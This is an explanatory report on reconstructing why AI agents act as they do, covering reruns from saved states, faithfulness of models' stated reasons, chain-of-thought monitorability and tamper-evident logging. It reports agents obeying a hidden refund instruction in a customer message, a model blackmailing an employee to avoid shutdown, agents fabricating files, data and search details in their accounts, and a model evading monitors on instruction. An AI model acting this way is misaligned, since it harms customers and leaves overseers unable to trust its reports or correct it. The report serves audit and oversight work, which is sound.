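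Shah uses resampling to find the step that caused a failure. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Resampling the lookup may prevent the refund, but only because the agent then makes its decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step where resampling still changes the outcome, here the decision.

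Some failures need two causes. The outdated balances in the billing case may have required both the rule that led to a cache and the old note that led the agent to keep balances too long. If removing either one would have prevented the failure, testing them separately would give each the full blame. For such steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case where two steps were jointly responsible for an effect of 0.91, the method assigned 0.44 to one and 0.45 to the other. Shah validated the program only on artificial cases of this kind.

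Other researchers have resampled the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compared 100 runs that included a given sentence with 100 that didn't. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to four models in a scenario where the model blackmails an employee who plans to shut it down. Sentences that set out a plan affected the decision more than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost no effect.

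Macar and colleagues also found that an idea they had removed could reappear later in the reasoning, so they resampled until it no longer did before measuring its effect. Testing a rule poses a similar problem. If the agent wrote "I can't add an index" earlier in the run, the context still contains a copy of the rule after someone deletes it from the instruction file.

In *CARL* (2025), a study of agents that search for information, resampling the action had almost no effect on the outcome in more than half of the states. Resampling tended to matter at steps where the model was less certain what to do next, so an investigator could rerun each step a few times and then concentrate on the steps where the actions vary.

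The number of reruns needed to show that one action is better than another depends on the size of the difference between them. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a cautious statistical rule for declaring one action better than the others. With 128 runs per action, the rule identified the best action 97.9% of the time when the gap in success rates was 40 percentage points. When the gap was 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs. Xu and colleagues also found that mixing up which results came from which saved state changed 8% to 13% of their conclusions, so a record of reruns needs to identify the saved state each one started from.

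### The billing example with its alternatives

In the billing case, the company saved the state just before the agent wrote the cache. The engineer restores it 100 times with the same model version and the rule against indexes still in place. The agent writes a cache in 82 runs, rewrites the slow query in 12 and asks the user a question in 6.

The 12% is an estimate. Shah's program reports a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, and the same formula works here:

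```
(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p = 0.12    n = 100    z = 1.96 for a 95% interval
result: 0.07 to 0.20
```

The agent's true rate of rewriting the query could therefore plausibly be from about 7% to 20%. A rarer option might not appear at all. If the agent takes an option with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An option with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

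The engineer then removes the rule, and any earlier mention of it, and repeats the test. This time the agent adds an index in 70 of the 100 runs, compared with none when the rule was in place. The 95% intervals are about 60% to 78% without the rule and 0% to 4% with it. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the engineer can conclude that the rule affected the agent's choice.

She can now add this to the record:

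```
declared           index (rejected: schema rule)
seen in trace      none
rerun from         saved state before write_cache; same model version
rule kept          100 runs: 82 cache, 12 rewritten query, 6 question to user
rule removed       100 runs: 70 add index, 30 other
effect of rule     index rises from 0% to 70% without it
effect of note     not tested
```

The reruns support the agent's statement that the rule counted against an index. They also turned up a rewritten query, which the agent had not listed and which might have solved the problem without storing any balances. The company could reconsider the ban, or keep it and tell agents to try rewriting a query before they add a cache.

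The test has one limitation that more runs wouldn't fix. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that editing what an agent sees at a saved point leaves the effects of its earlier actions in place. The billing agent had the rule from the start and may have avoided looking at the existing indexes because of it. To measure the rule's full effect, the engineer would have to restart the task without it.

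### What the model might have done and what it weighed

The 12 rewritten queries show that the model could easily have chosen to rewrite the query in the original run. But it may not have compared that option with a cache in that run, because each rerun may involve a line of thought that never occurred the first time.

Research on models' internal states might provide more direct evidence, but it is at an early stage. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave models path-finding puzzles with two correct routes and one decoy. In some models, the internal state before the answer held more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that such a signal has several possible explanations. The model may have worked out where the other route led, it may have only encoded the layout of the puzzle, or the program that read the internal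 state may have learned to work out the route on its own. For now, a record should list the rewritten query as an estimated alternative, not as one the agent considered.

The results also depend on what counts as the same choice. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a model called Sonnet reached the same decision every time in 41 of 50 compliance cases, but used the same sequence of tools every time in only 22. The engineer counted 82 caches as one alternative, though some may have kept balances for a minute and others for a month. If the aim is to explain the outdated balances, she should count caches that keep balances for different lengths of time separately.

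### When reruns fail

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same state as the original, and a saved state may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, using tools that failed at random. They restored 24 saved states whose fingerprints matched exactly. When the tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the restored runs differed from the original, and at a 20% failure rate, 20 did.

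The saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so the error showed up only when Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared them with the original run. Saving the missing position removed every difference. They recommend that anyone who uses reruns to explain an agent's behaviour also report how closely an unedited rerun matches the original.

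Saving and restoring files takes fairly little storage and time. The coding-agent checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) averaged about 14 megabytes and took about 10 seconds to restore, so restoring alone would add roughly half an hour to the engineer's 200 reruns if she did them one after another. But these checkpoints contain only the files and the conversation, not running programs or open tool sessions, which may also affect what the agent does next.

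A newer model is not a substitute for one the vendor has withdrawn. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, interrupted coding agents partway through a task and continued each run with either the same model or a different one. After an early switch, 74% to 77% of runs differed from the original at the next action. When the same model continued, 6% of runs differed for one of the two models tested and 35% for the other.

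This is also a problem for a feature of the Agent Execution Record called mock replay, which gives a new model the tool results from an old run. If the new model would have made a different request, it still receives the result of the old one. Mock replay can still show how two models interpret the same evidence, but not how the new model would have investigated.

Unchanged reruns are still necessary when a model's randomness is set to zero. At that setting, one of Gonuguntla's two models departed from its original run in more than 90% of reruns, and the other did so in about half. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run, and attributes every later difference to the missing document. That attribution would be justified only if the agent always did the same thing when nothing had changed.

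Outside systems make reruns difficult in another way, because an investigator can't send the same payment 100 times. Shah excludes real tools with side effects for this reason. If the decision is the model's next action, the harness can record the request without carrying it out. To rerun a choice that takes several steps, the investigator needs a working copy of everything the agent used. Gonuguntla rebuilt the starting point correctly in 707 of 708 cases, but those were programming tasks in sealed containers, with no live customer table that could change before the rerun.

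## Can an agent's own account of its reasons be trusted?

An agent's account of its reasons can be useful evidence, but it isn't reliable. In experiments, models often leave out information that changed their answers. An investigator can therefore learn more from what an account mentions than from what it omits.

### Reasoning text, required reasons and later explanations

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A harness can also require the agent to give a reason in a fixed format before each action, such as the intent field in the Agent Execution Record. Someone can also ask the agent to explain itself afterward.

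| Kind of reason | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Information and plans that the model put into words before acting | That the model mentioned everything that mattered |
| Required reason | What the agent stated before it knew the result, in a form that a program can compare across runs | That the stated reason led to the action |
| Later explanation | A possible cause for an investigator to test | That the agent had this reason when it acted |

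The timing of a stated reason matters because a model's earlier text is part of its input as it continues. A reason written before an action can therefore influence the action, but one written afterwards can't, and by then the outcome may be in the model's context. If the harness has compacted the session in the meantime, the model may be explaining a step that is no longer there.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, questions whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour come from genuine introspection, and notes that a model may give a misleading reason because it tends to agree with the user. It also cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse. Requiring an agent to give reasons may therefore change the behaviour that those reasons are meant to explain.

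### Experiments with planted hints

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the action. Researchers usually test it by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably had an effect, and a faithful account would include the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that hints such as an answer from a supposed expert could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested two models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. Accounts that left out the hints tended to be longer than those that mentioned them, so detail is not a reliable sign of completeness.

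Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of those answers for which the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

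Measured faithfulness depends heavily on who or what does the scoring, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young cites earlier work in which three scoring methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The kind of hint also matters. In a separate study of DeepSeek-R1 that Young describes, the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only harmful hints could make a model's accounts look much more complete than they are.

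Young also searched for keywords referring to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress this information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that an answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a company that logs only the final answers will lose most of these references.

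### Information that arrives through a tool

Agents get much of their information from files, databases and stored memories. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report information from these sources as often as they report what a user tells them. They gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts that revealed a user's preference, along with 100 that didn't. In one scenario, the model had to discuss a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt revealed the user's political views.

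The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some versions stated the preference directly, while others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. Gema and colleagues then measured how often an answer followed the preference without any statement in the reasoning that the model had decided to tailor it:

`unrecorded rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with the decision in the reasoning)`

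If half the answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

All 15 models left the decision unrecorded more often when the preference came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Among answers that followed a preference, every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference.

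Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer. The gap between how well the models reported user messages and how well they reported tool results narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting what the user had told them. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

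The reasoning also helped a reviewer only a little. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge from each transcript whether the answer had followed a preference. Given the context, answer and reasoning, it had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the reasoning lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better with the reasoning in both cases.

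These were mostly questions of opinion or tone, and the researchers had filled in the tool call beforehand. They also used a language model to judge whether the reasoning recorded a decision, although a second judge reproduced the main differences. In the billing case, the outdated note about balances came from the agent's memory store. If the pattern holds for facts as well as preferences, the agent might not mention the note in its reasoning even if the note determined how long the cache kept each balance.

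### Reasons required before the action

A required reason is easier to check because the agent has to put its decision in a known place. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with agents playing poker. Before each move, an agent wrote down its equity (its estimated share of the pot if the hand were played out), the pot odds (the cost of continuing as a share of the pot), the rule it was using, and its decision.

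The agents nearly always did what they said they would. The stated decision contradicted the move in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, though DeepSeek-Reasoner gave a readable decision in only 62% of its responses. When Wang used a program to guess the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22% to 26% for the two models with enough prose to read. The program often picked an option that the agent had mentioned but not chosen. Anyone searching free-text reasoning for contradictions could easily make the same mistake.

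The decision didn't always follow from the reasons, however. One entry contained, in shortened form:

```
equity      0.42
pot odds    0.167
rule        raise if equity exceeds pot odds by more than 0.05
decision    call
```

The agent should have raised under its own rule, since 0.42 is well above 0.217. It called instead, and then referred to the hand's "marginal strength". The labelled fields would have led a reader to think that the rule decided the action, when something else evidently outweighed it.

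Among wrong decisions with every field filled in, about a third of Haiku's were of this kind, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's departures from its rule were on the cautious side, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Wang could find these contradictions because the rule was arithmetic. Few reasons in a coding agent's log are so easy to check. "No schema changes, so I'll add a cache" is consistent with the rule against indexes, but the rule would also have allowed the agent to rewrite the query. Vispute and Kadam warn that agents may fill in such fields with plausible but empty text, and that asking for structured reasons may produce more words without more insight.

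Free-text reasoning can conflict with an action too. *Mind the GAP* (2026) flags runs in which an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning but then makes a forbidden tool call. The method finds these mentions by searching for set patterns of words, so it can miss a warning phrased differently.

### Explanations and summaries in two software projects

In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied what a coding agent told its user while building a 21,000-line Python program. Claude models wrote all the code, tests and commits. Leith split the agent's 678 responses into separate claims, and two language models from competing companies checked about 3,900 of these claims against the code, the session transcripts and later results. A person reviewed a sample of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% for every type of claim.

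| Type of claim | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% |
| What caused a problem | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% |

The last figure looks worse than it is because it counts proposals that the user turned down. Without them, it rises to 93.4%. Between 21% and 23% of responses contained at least one false claim, even when proposed fixes were excluded.

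In one exchange, the user couldn't find a file that the agent had mentioned. The agent said the file was in its sandbox, where the user's commands couldn't reach it. The agent then ran the same command and got the same error. The file had never existed, because a tool outage had made every attempt to create it fail without warning.

Leith could discover this because the transcript contained the failed attempts. The coding tool deleted transcripts after 30 days by default, and some were lost before Leith noticed. The surviving ones also showed errors in 15 of 105 rounds of code writing. The agent fixed all of these errors before committing, so they don't appear in the commit history.

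Applying these accuracy figures to an agent's reasons would be a mistake. The figures come from one project, and most of the claims were about software that a checker could run or read. No file records the true reason for an agent's choice the way a test log records the number of tests passed.

Session summaries have a different weakness. They can be true and still leave out the important decision. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Idaho National Laboratory, where the team used coding agents to extend TMAP8, which simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion reactor materials. The project follows a nuclear quality standard, and the team wanted each change to come with a human-readable log of the AI interactions.

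Bhave and colleagues kept the machine-readable session logs and had an AI write readable summaries of them. They report that the summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They give no count or example to support this observation, but they had the full logs and had directed the work.

They suggest adding instructions to `AGENTS.md` to preserve important decisions. That may help, although they also found that agents neglected the file's instructions during long sessions. For the raw log, they recommend a script that adds it to each commit automatically. This can ensure that the full log is present, but not that the summary is any good. They also propose saving space by keeping only simplified or compressed versions of older logs. Lossless compression would be harmless, but replacing the only full log with a summary would bring back the original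 problem.

A reviewer may not be able to rely on an agent to say when it is unsure, either. When the team asked an agent to read data points from a published graph, it made some of them up and gave no sign of doubt. The team eventually did the work by hand.

### Hidden reasoning and less readable models

Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so their customers can't log the full reasoning. A provider's summary carries the same risk as the TMAP8 summaries, since the customer can't see what it left out. The measure in *Mind the GAP* works only for models that expose their reasoning.

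A log can lack a model's reasoning even when the provider makes it available. Wang notes that DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field from its answer, so a harness that saves only the answer will discard the reasoning. A log should therefore record whether it holds the full reasoning or a summary, and whether the provider withheld any missing text or the harness dropped it.

Full reasoning may also become less informative as models change. Developers discuss this in terms of monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

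OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease". OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a less readable model doesn't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

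Astra's design may be part of the problem. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

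In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with some changes in architecture, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

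Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. However, text can predict an action well without giving the reason for it. For example, "I'll add a cache" predicts that the model will add a cache but doesn't explain why.

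### The case for self-reports

Vispute and Kadam defend self-reported reasons by comparing them with doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions. Both are people's own accounts of their decisions and are central to audits and quality improvement. Vispute and Kadam assert this in one sentence and cite no evidence, but the comparison is reasonable for some purposes.

A judicial opinion has to give reasons that justify the result, and a higher court can overturn the decision if those reasons are bad. The opinion doesn't have to describe everything that went through the judge's mind. The reason an agent gives before acting can work the same way. If an agent asks to delete a table because "no program uses it", a reviewer can check whether that is true, and refuse if it isn't, without knowing what caused the request.

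The comparison with doctors' notes is weaker after something has gone wrong. An investigator then wants to know the actual cause, and a good justification may have had nothing to do with it. Doctors' notes are more useful here because they are kept with test results and prescriptions, and because colleagues can question the doctor, who is answerable for what the notes say. An agent can also answer questions, but its answer is another self-report, and it can't be held accountable if that answer is false.

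Vispute and Kadam also point out that stated reasons can be compared with actions. An agent that says it is ruling out a fault in the name lookup should have run a name lookup, and software can check this automatically. The comparison will expose a check that never happened, but if an action fits two reasons, an investigator would need reruns to find out which one led to it, as in the billing case.

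Even an unfaithful account can contain a useful warning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) accept that monitors which read a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend using them alongside other safety methods. If an agent writes that it will split a payment to stay below an approval limit, the company should investigate, even if nobody can prove that this sentence caused the payment.

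An agent's failure to mention a factor in its reasoning is much weaker evidence about that factor's influence than a mention would be. If an agent ranks job applicants and its reasoning never mentions gaps in their employment, the employer can't conclude that the gaps had no effect on the ranking.

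## Who should write the log, and how is it kept complete and unaltered?

Software outside the agent's control should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave out or misreport what it did. Cryptography can reveal later changes to the entries, but it can't show that the entries were true when written or that the log is complete.

An agent can write a false log without intending to deceive, because the model that makes a mistake also writes the entry about it and may repeat the mistake there. An agent that can access the log file may also overwrite earlier entries. Withholding a logging tool from the agent, as K-Dense BYOK does, doesn't prevent overwriting if the agent can run shell commands under an account that owns the file.

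### Where to put the recorder

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program, with the agent writing the entries | The agent's account of each step, including its stated reason | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong |
| In the harness | The model's input, the tool calls it requests, refusals and approvals | What a script does after the harness starts it |
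| Between the harness and its tools | Each request as sent, and the response | Actions that don't go through the recorder, and side effects inside a tool |
| In the operating system | Processes, files and network connections, including those a script starts | The purpose of an action, and events on remote servers |

The harness's gap in coverage also affects systems that block actions. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks on tool calls can miss activity that a system confining the whole running program would cover.

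A recorder between the harness and the tools is usually a gateway that every call must pass through. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, the gateway logs each call, the decision to allow or refuse it, and an identifier that links the call to the rest of the run. The log also needs the call's arguments, because a call that sets the number of running copies of a program may be routine if the number is five but shuts the program down if it is zero.

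A tool may also do more than the gateway's log shows. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that tool descriptions can omit capabilities or side effects, so it also examines each tool's source code and runtime behavior.

Some systems use several recorders. *ElephantBroker* (2026) checks each tool call in the harness and also puts a proxy between the agent and the model. The proxy scans the text passing in both directions, so it can catch a tool request that bypasses the first check.

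An operating-system recorder is out of the agent's reach only while the agent lacks administrator rights. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021) note in *SealFS* that intruders usually forge log files to hide evidence. On a completely compromised machine, an intruder's code can run in the kernel, where many of these recorders also run.

### Three interceptors and a reconciler

In the Agent Execution Record, the agent writes the entries for its own steps. Vispute and Kadam therefore add three interceptors that record its actions separately:

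| Interceptor | How it works | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Tool proxy | A wrapper around each tool server copies the messages that pass through it | Every request and response |
| Shell trap | Bash, the program that runs the agent's commands, logs each command before running it | The command, its arguments, the time and the process number |
| File watcher | A background program monitors the agent's working folders | Files created, changed or deleted |

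The proxy covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. All three interceptors write to a folder that the agent can read but not change.

Vispute and Kadam say that the agent can't disable the shell trap, which seems too strong. Bash lets any command remove a trap, although the trap would log that command first. A Python script can also start other programs without using Bash. And because the trap runs inside the agent's own shell, it would need a separate helper to write to a folder that the agent can't change, which Vispute and Kadam don't describe.

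After each session, a program called the reconciler compares the agent's account with the intercepted calls. It looks for calls that appear in only one of the two records, and for differences in the tool's name or its inputs. A hypothetical result might look like this:

```
agent's account                  intercepted call                 finding
search, region=Montreal          search, region=Ashburn           inputs differ
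check listeners, all nodes       check listeners, all nodes       match
check memory, node 3             none                             fabricated
none                             delete old_report.txt            hidden
```

The first line is the real error mentioned earlier, from Vispute and Kadam's own deployment. An engineer who relied on the agent's account could have ruled out a fault in Montreal when nobody had checked for one. The intercepted request reveals the error, whatever the agent's reason for reporting the wrong region.

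The reconciler also gives each session a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which it writes into the record so that the agent can't alter it. The score combines five measures: coverage of tool calls, coverage of shell commands, matching tool names, fabricated calls and hidden calls. It doesn't include matching inputs, the check that catches the Montreal error, so a session with the same error might score well. Vispute and Kadam don't explain how to weight the measures and haven't published any scores.

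An auditor would learn more from the list of mismatches than from the score, because a hidden call that deletes a customer's file matters more than ten that list a folder's contents.

### How a log becomes tamper-evident

An independent recorder keeps the agent from writing the log, but an employee or an intruder might still change it afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) ranks protection against such changes from level 0 to level 3. The last row of the table below goes beyond that scale.

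| Level | Protection | Who could still change the log unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can edit the file |
| 1 | Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions | Whoever controls the storage |
| 2 | Hash chain | Anyone who can replace every entry from the altered one onwards |
| 3 | Digital signatures | Whoever holds the signing key |
| – | Outside witness | Someone who acts before the witness receives a fingerprint, or with the witness's help |

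In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the fingerprint of the one before:

`fingerprint(n) = SHA-256(entry n + fingerprint(n − 1))`

A three-entry log might look like this, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

```
    entry                                   previous    fingerprint
1   agent reads customer records            none        7a1c
2   policy check blocks email, version 1    7a1c        e42d
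3   reviewer approves email, version 2      e42d        90bf
```

Suppose an employee changes "blocks" to "passes" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 51a8, but entry 3 still contains e42d, so the auditor can tell that something has changed.

The employee could avoid this by recalculating the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3, which takes almost no time. The chain would then be consistent again but end in c3d0 instead of 90bf. Only someone who had kept 90bf would notice. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a valid chain of two entries.

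If the recorder signs each entry with a secret key, the employee can't produce a valid replacement without the key. But a company that holds the key could rewrite its own log and sign it again. Level 3 is therefore weak protection when the company itself is under suspicion, unless someone outside the company also has a copy of the latest fingerprint.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a system for cases where nobody trusts the log keeper. After each new entry, the log keeper signs and releases a fingerprint of the whole log so far. The programs that submit entries pass these fingerprints to outside auditors, who can then demand proof that a particular entry is still in the log, or that the current log extends an earlier version. The auditors also have to compare fingerprints, since a dishonest log keeper might show each of them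 a different log.

Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." A company could maintain a perfect hash chain for years and still miss tampering if nobody checked the chain.

Checking a plain hash chain can be slow because an auditor needs every entry between two fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach instead combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the log keeper supplies only about one fingerprint for each round of pairing. A log of 80 million entries takes about 27 rounds. The proof took 3 KB in their prototype, compared with as much as 800 MB for a hash chain.

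A single agent run rarely needs a tree, but a company with thousands of agents might. The method is well established. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

A log needs protection before anyone tampers with it. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and stops an attacker who takes over a machine from reading earlier entries or changing them unnoticed. It doesn't protect entries made after the takeover. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

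Agent developers have only recently begun to use these methods. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) listed the lack of signed action logs and tamper-evident trails among the gaps in AI governance. Microsoft now describes a control system that keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call. The chain adds little delay. In *Governed MCP* (2026), which checks tool calls inside an operating system's kernel, adding an entry to the chain took 0.73 microseconds.

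### What a valid chain can't show

A valid chain, checked against a witness's copy, shows that nobody has changed the entries since the witness received the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true. If the agent in Vispute and Kadam's case had written its account directly into a hash chain, the chain would have preserved "Montreal" unchanged. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could submit garbage to their log, and the log would then prove only that those entries remained in it.

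A valid chain also does not show that the log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded has no fingerprint in the chain. To find such omissions, an auditor has to compare the log with another record, such as a second recorder's log, the database's own log or a bank statement.

### Aegis: recording before the call runs

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines several of these protections in one program. Aegis adds code to the agent's existing software to pause each tool call and send it to a gateway. The gateway extracts the text from the call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns associated with attacks, and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Aegis signs a record of each decision and adds it to a hash chain, which corresponds to level 3.

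| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Added delay, 1,000 calls | Median 8.3 ms; 99% took 23.1 ms or less |
| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |
| Attacks blocked | 48 of 48 |

Few users would notice the delay, since a model often takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But Yuan and colleagues tested a local installation, and a gateway on a distant server would probably add more delay. One of their charts gives a slightly different median, 8.1 ms.

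The 1.2% false-alarm rate may not hold for a company's own agents. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that used `OR` between conditions, a pattern that resembles a common attack. An agent that often writes such queries could trigger far more false alarms than one that only reads files.

Aegis's perfect score against 48 attacks is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones, because Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from known techniques. They acknowledge that a system based on rules and patterns may miss attacks it hasn't seen before. The tests also didn't measure whether the audit log was complete. Aegis can't record calls the agent makes outside the software Aegis has modified, so a script that contacts a service directly could leave no entry.

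Nian and colleagues cite Aegis as evidence that auditable agents are practical. The papers share authors, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. The results do show that a company can record tool calls before they run without slowing the agent much.

### Sub-agents and logs split between organisations

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the recorder covers only the first agent's harness, the log may contain the request and the answer but omit what the sub-agent did in between, such as reading fifty files or trying three forbidden actions.

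To avoid this gap, the sub-agent needs its own recorder, and both logs need a shared identifier. Vispute and Kadam suggest a higher-level record that uses the investigation's identifier to join the records of several agents, but they leave its design to future work. Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of agents and people who passed the task along.

The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a delivery company's agent to reroute a parcel, and the second agent uses a mapping service. Each organisation holds part of the record. If the parcel goes to the wrong address, the retailer can prove that nobody has changed its own log, but it can't tell from that log why the mistake happened. The delivery company may refuse to share its log because it includes other customers' data.

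Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem how several parties can reach a joint verdict when none of them holds the complete record. It might help if each party saved a fingerprint of every message it sent or received. An auditor could then confirm that the retailer's request was the one the delivery company received, even if the two systems used different identifiers. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal what happened inside either company.

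Records also get separated from the work they describe. When people copy an agent's answer into an email or report, they usually leave out the run identifier, the agent's name and any link to the log.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Implicit execution tracing is a way to identify which agent wrote each part of a text after that information has been lost. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key. As the model generates text, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely, in a pattern that depends on the preceding tokens. The signal is weak in any one token but builds up over a longer passage.

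An auditor who has a register of the keys can later look for these patterns:

1. For each agent, the auditor's program measures how well a short stretch of text fits that agent's pattern.
2. It moves along the text and repeats the measurement.
3. Where the best-fitting agent changes, it marks a boundary.
4. It assigns each segment to the agent whose pattern fits best.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models dividing the same text without the hidden signal got no more than about a third right. The signal made no significant difference to a small model's scores on two sets of maths problems.

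A second test was closer to what an investigator needs. It used transcripts of failed runs and asked a language model which agent was responsible for the failure. The researchers tried three ways of asking, so the table gives a range for each condition:

| | Original transcript | Agents' names removed | Boundaries between messages scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracing | 35–54% | 0–4% | 25–34% |
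| With tracing | 33–54% | 22–24% | 35–37% |

Removing the names sharply reduced accuracy, even with tracing. At best, the model identified the responsible agent about a quarter of the time and found the exact step that caused the failure in only 4% to 15% of cases. The improvement over no tracing is also less impressive than it looks, because the model has almost no way to answer correctly from a transcript without names. The model was often wrong even with the original transcript, so better tracing alone wouldn't solve the problem.

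The method works only if every agent applies its key while generating text. This requires access to the model's token probabilities at each step, which a company that rents a model from a vendor may not have. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the paper doesn't test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it.

Even when it works perfectly, implicit execution tracing recovers attribution and not provenance, so it can't replace a log.

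## What have investigators reconstructed from agents' logs after real incidents?

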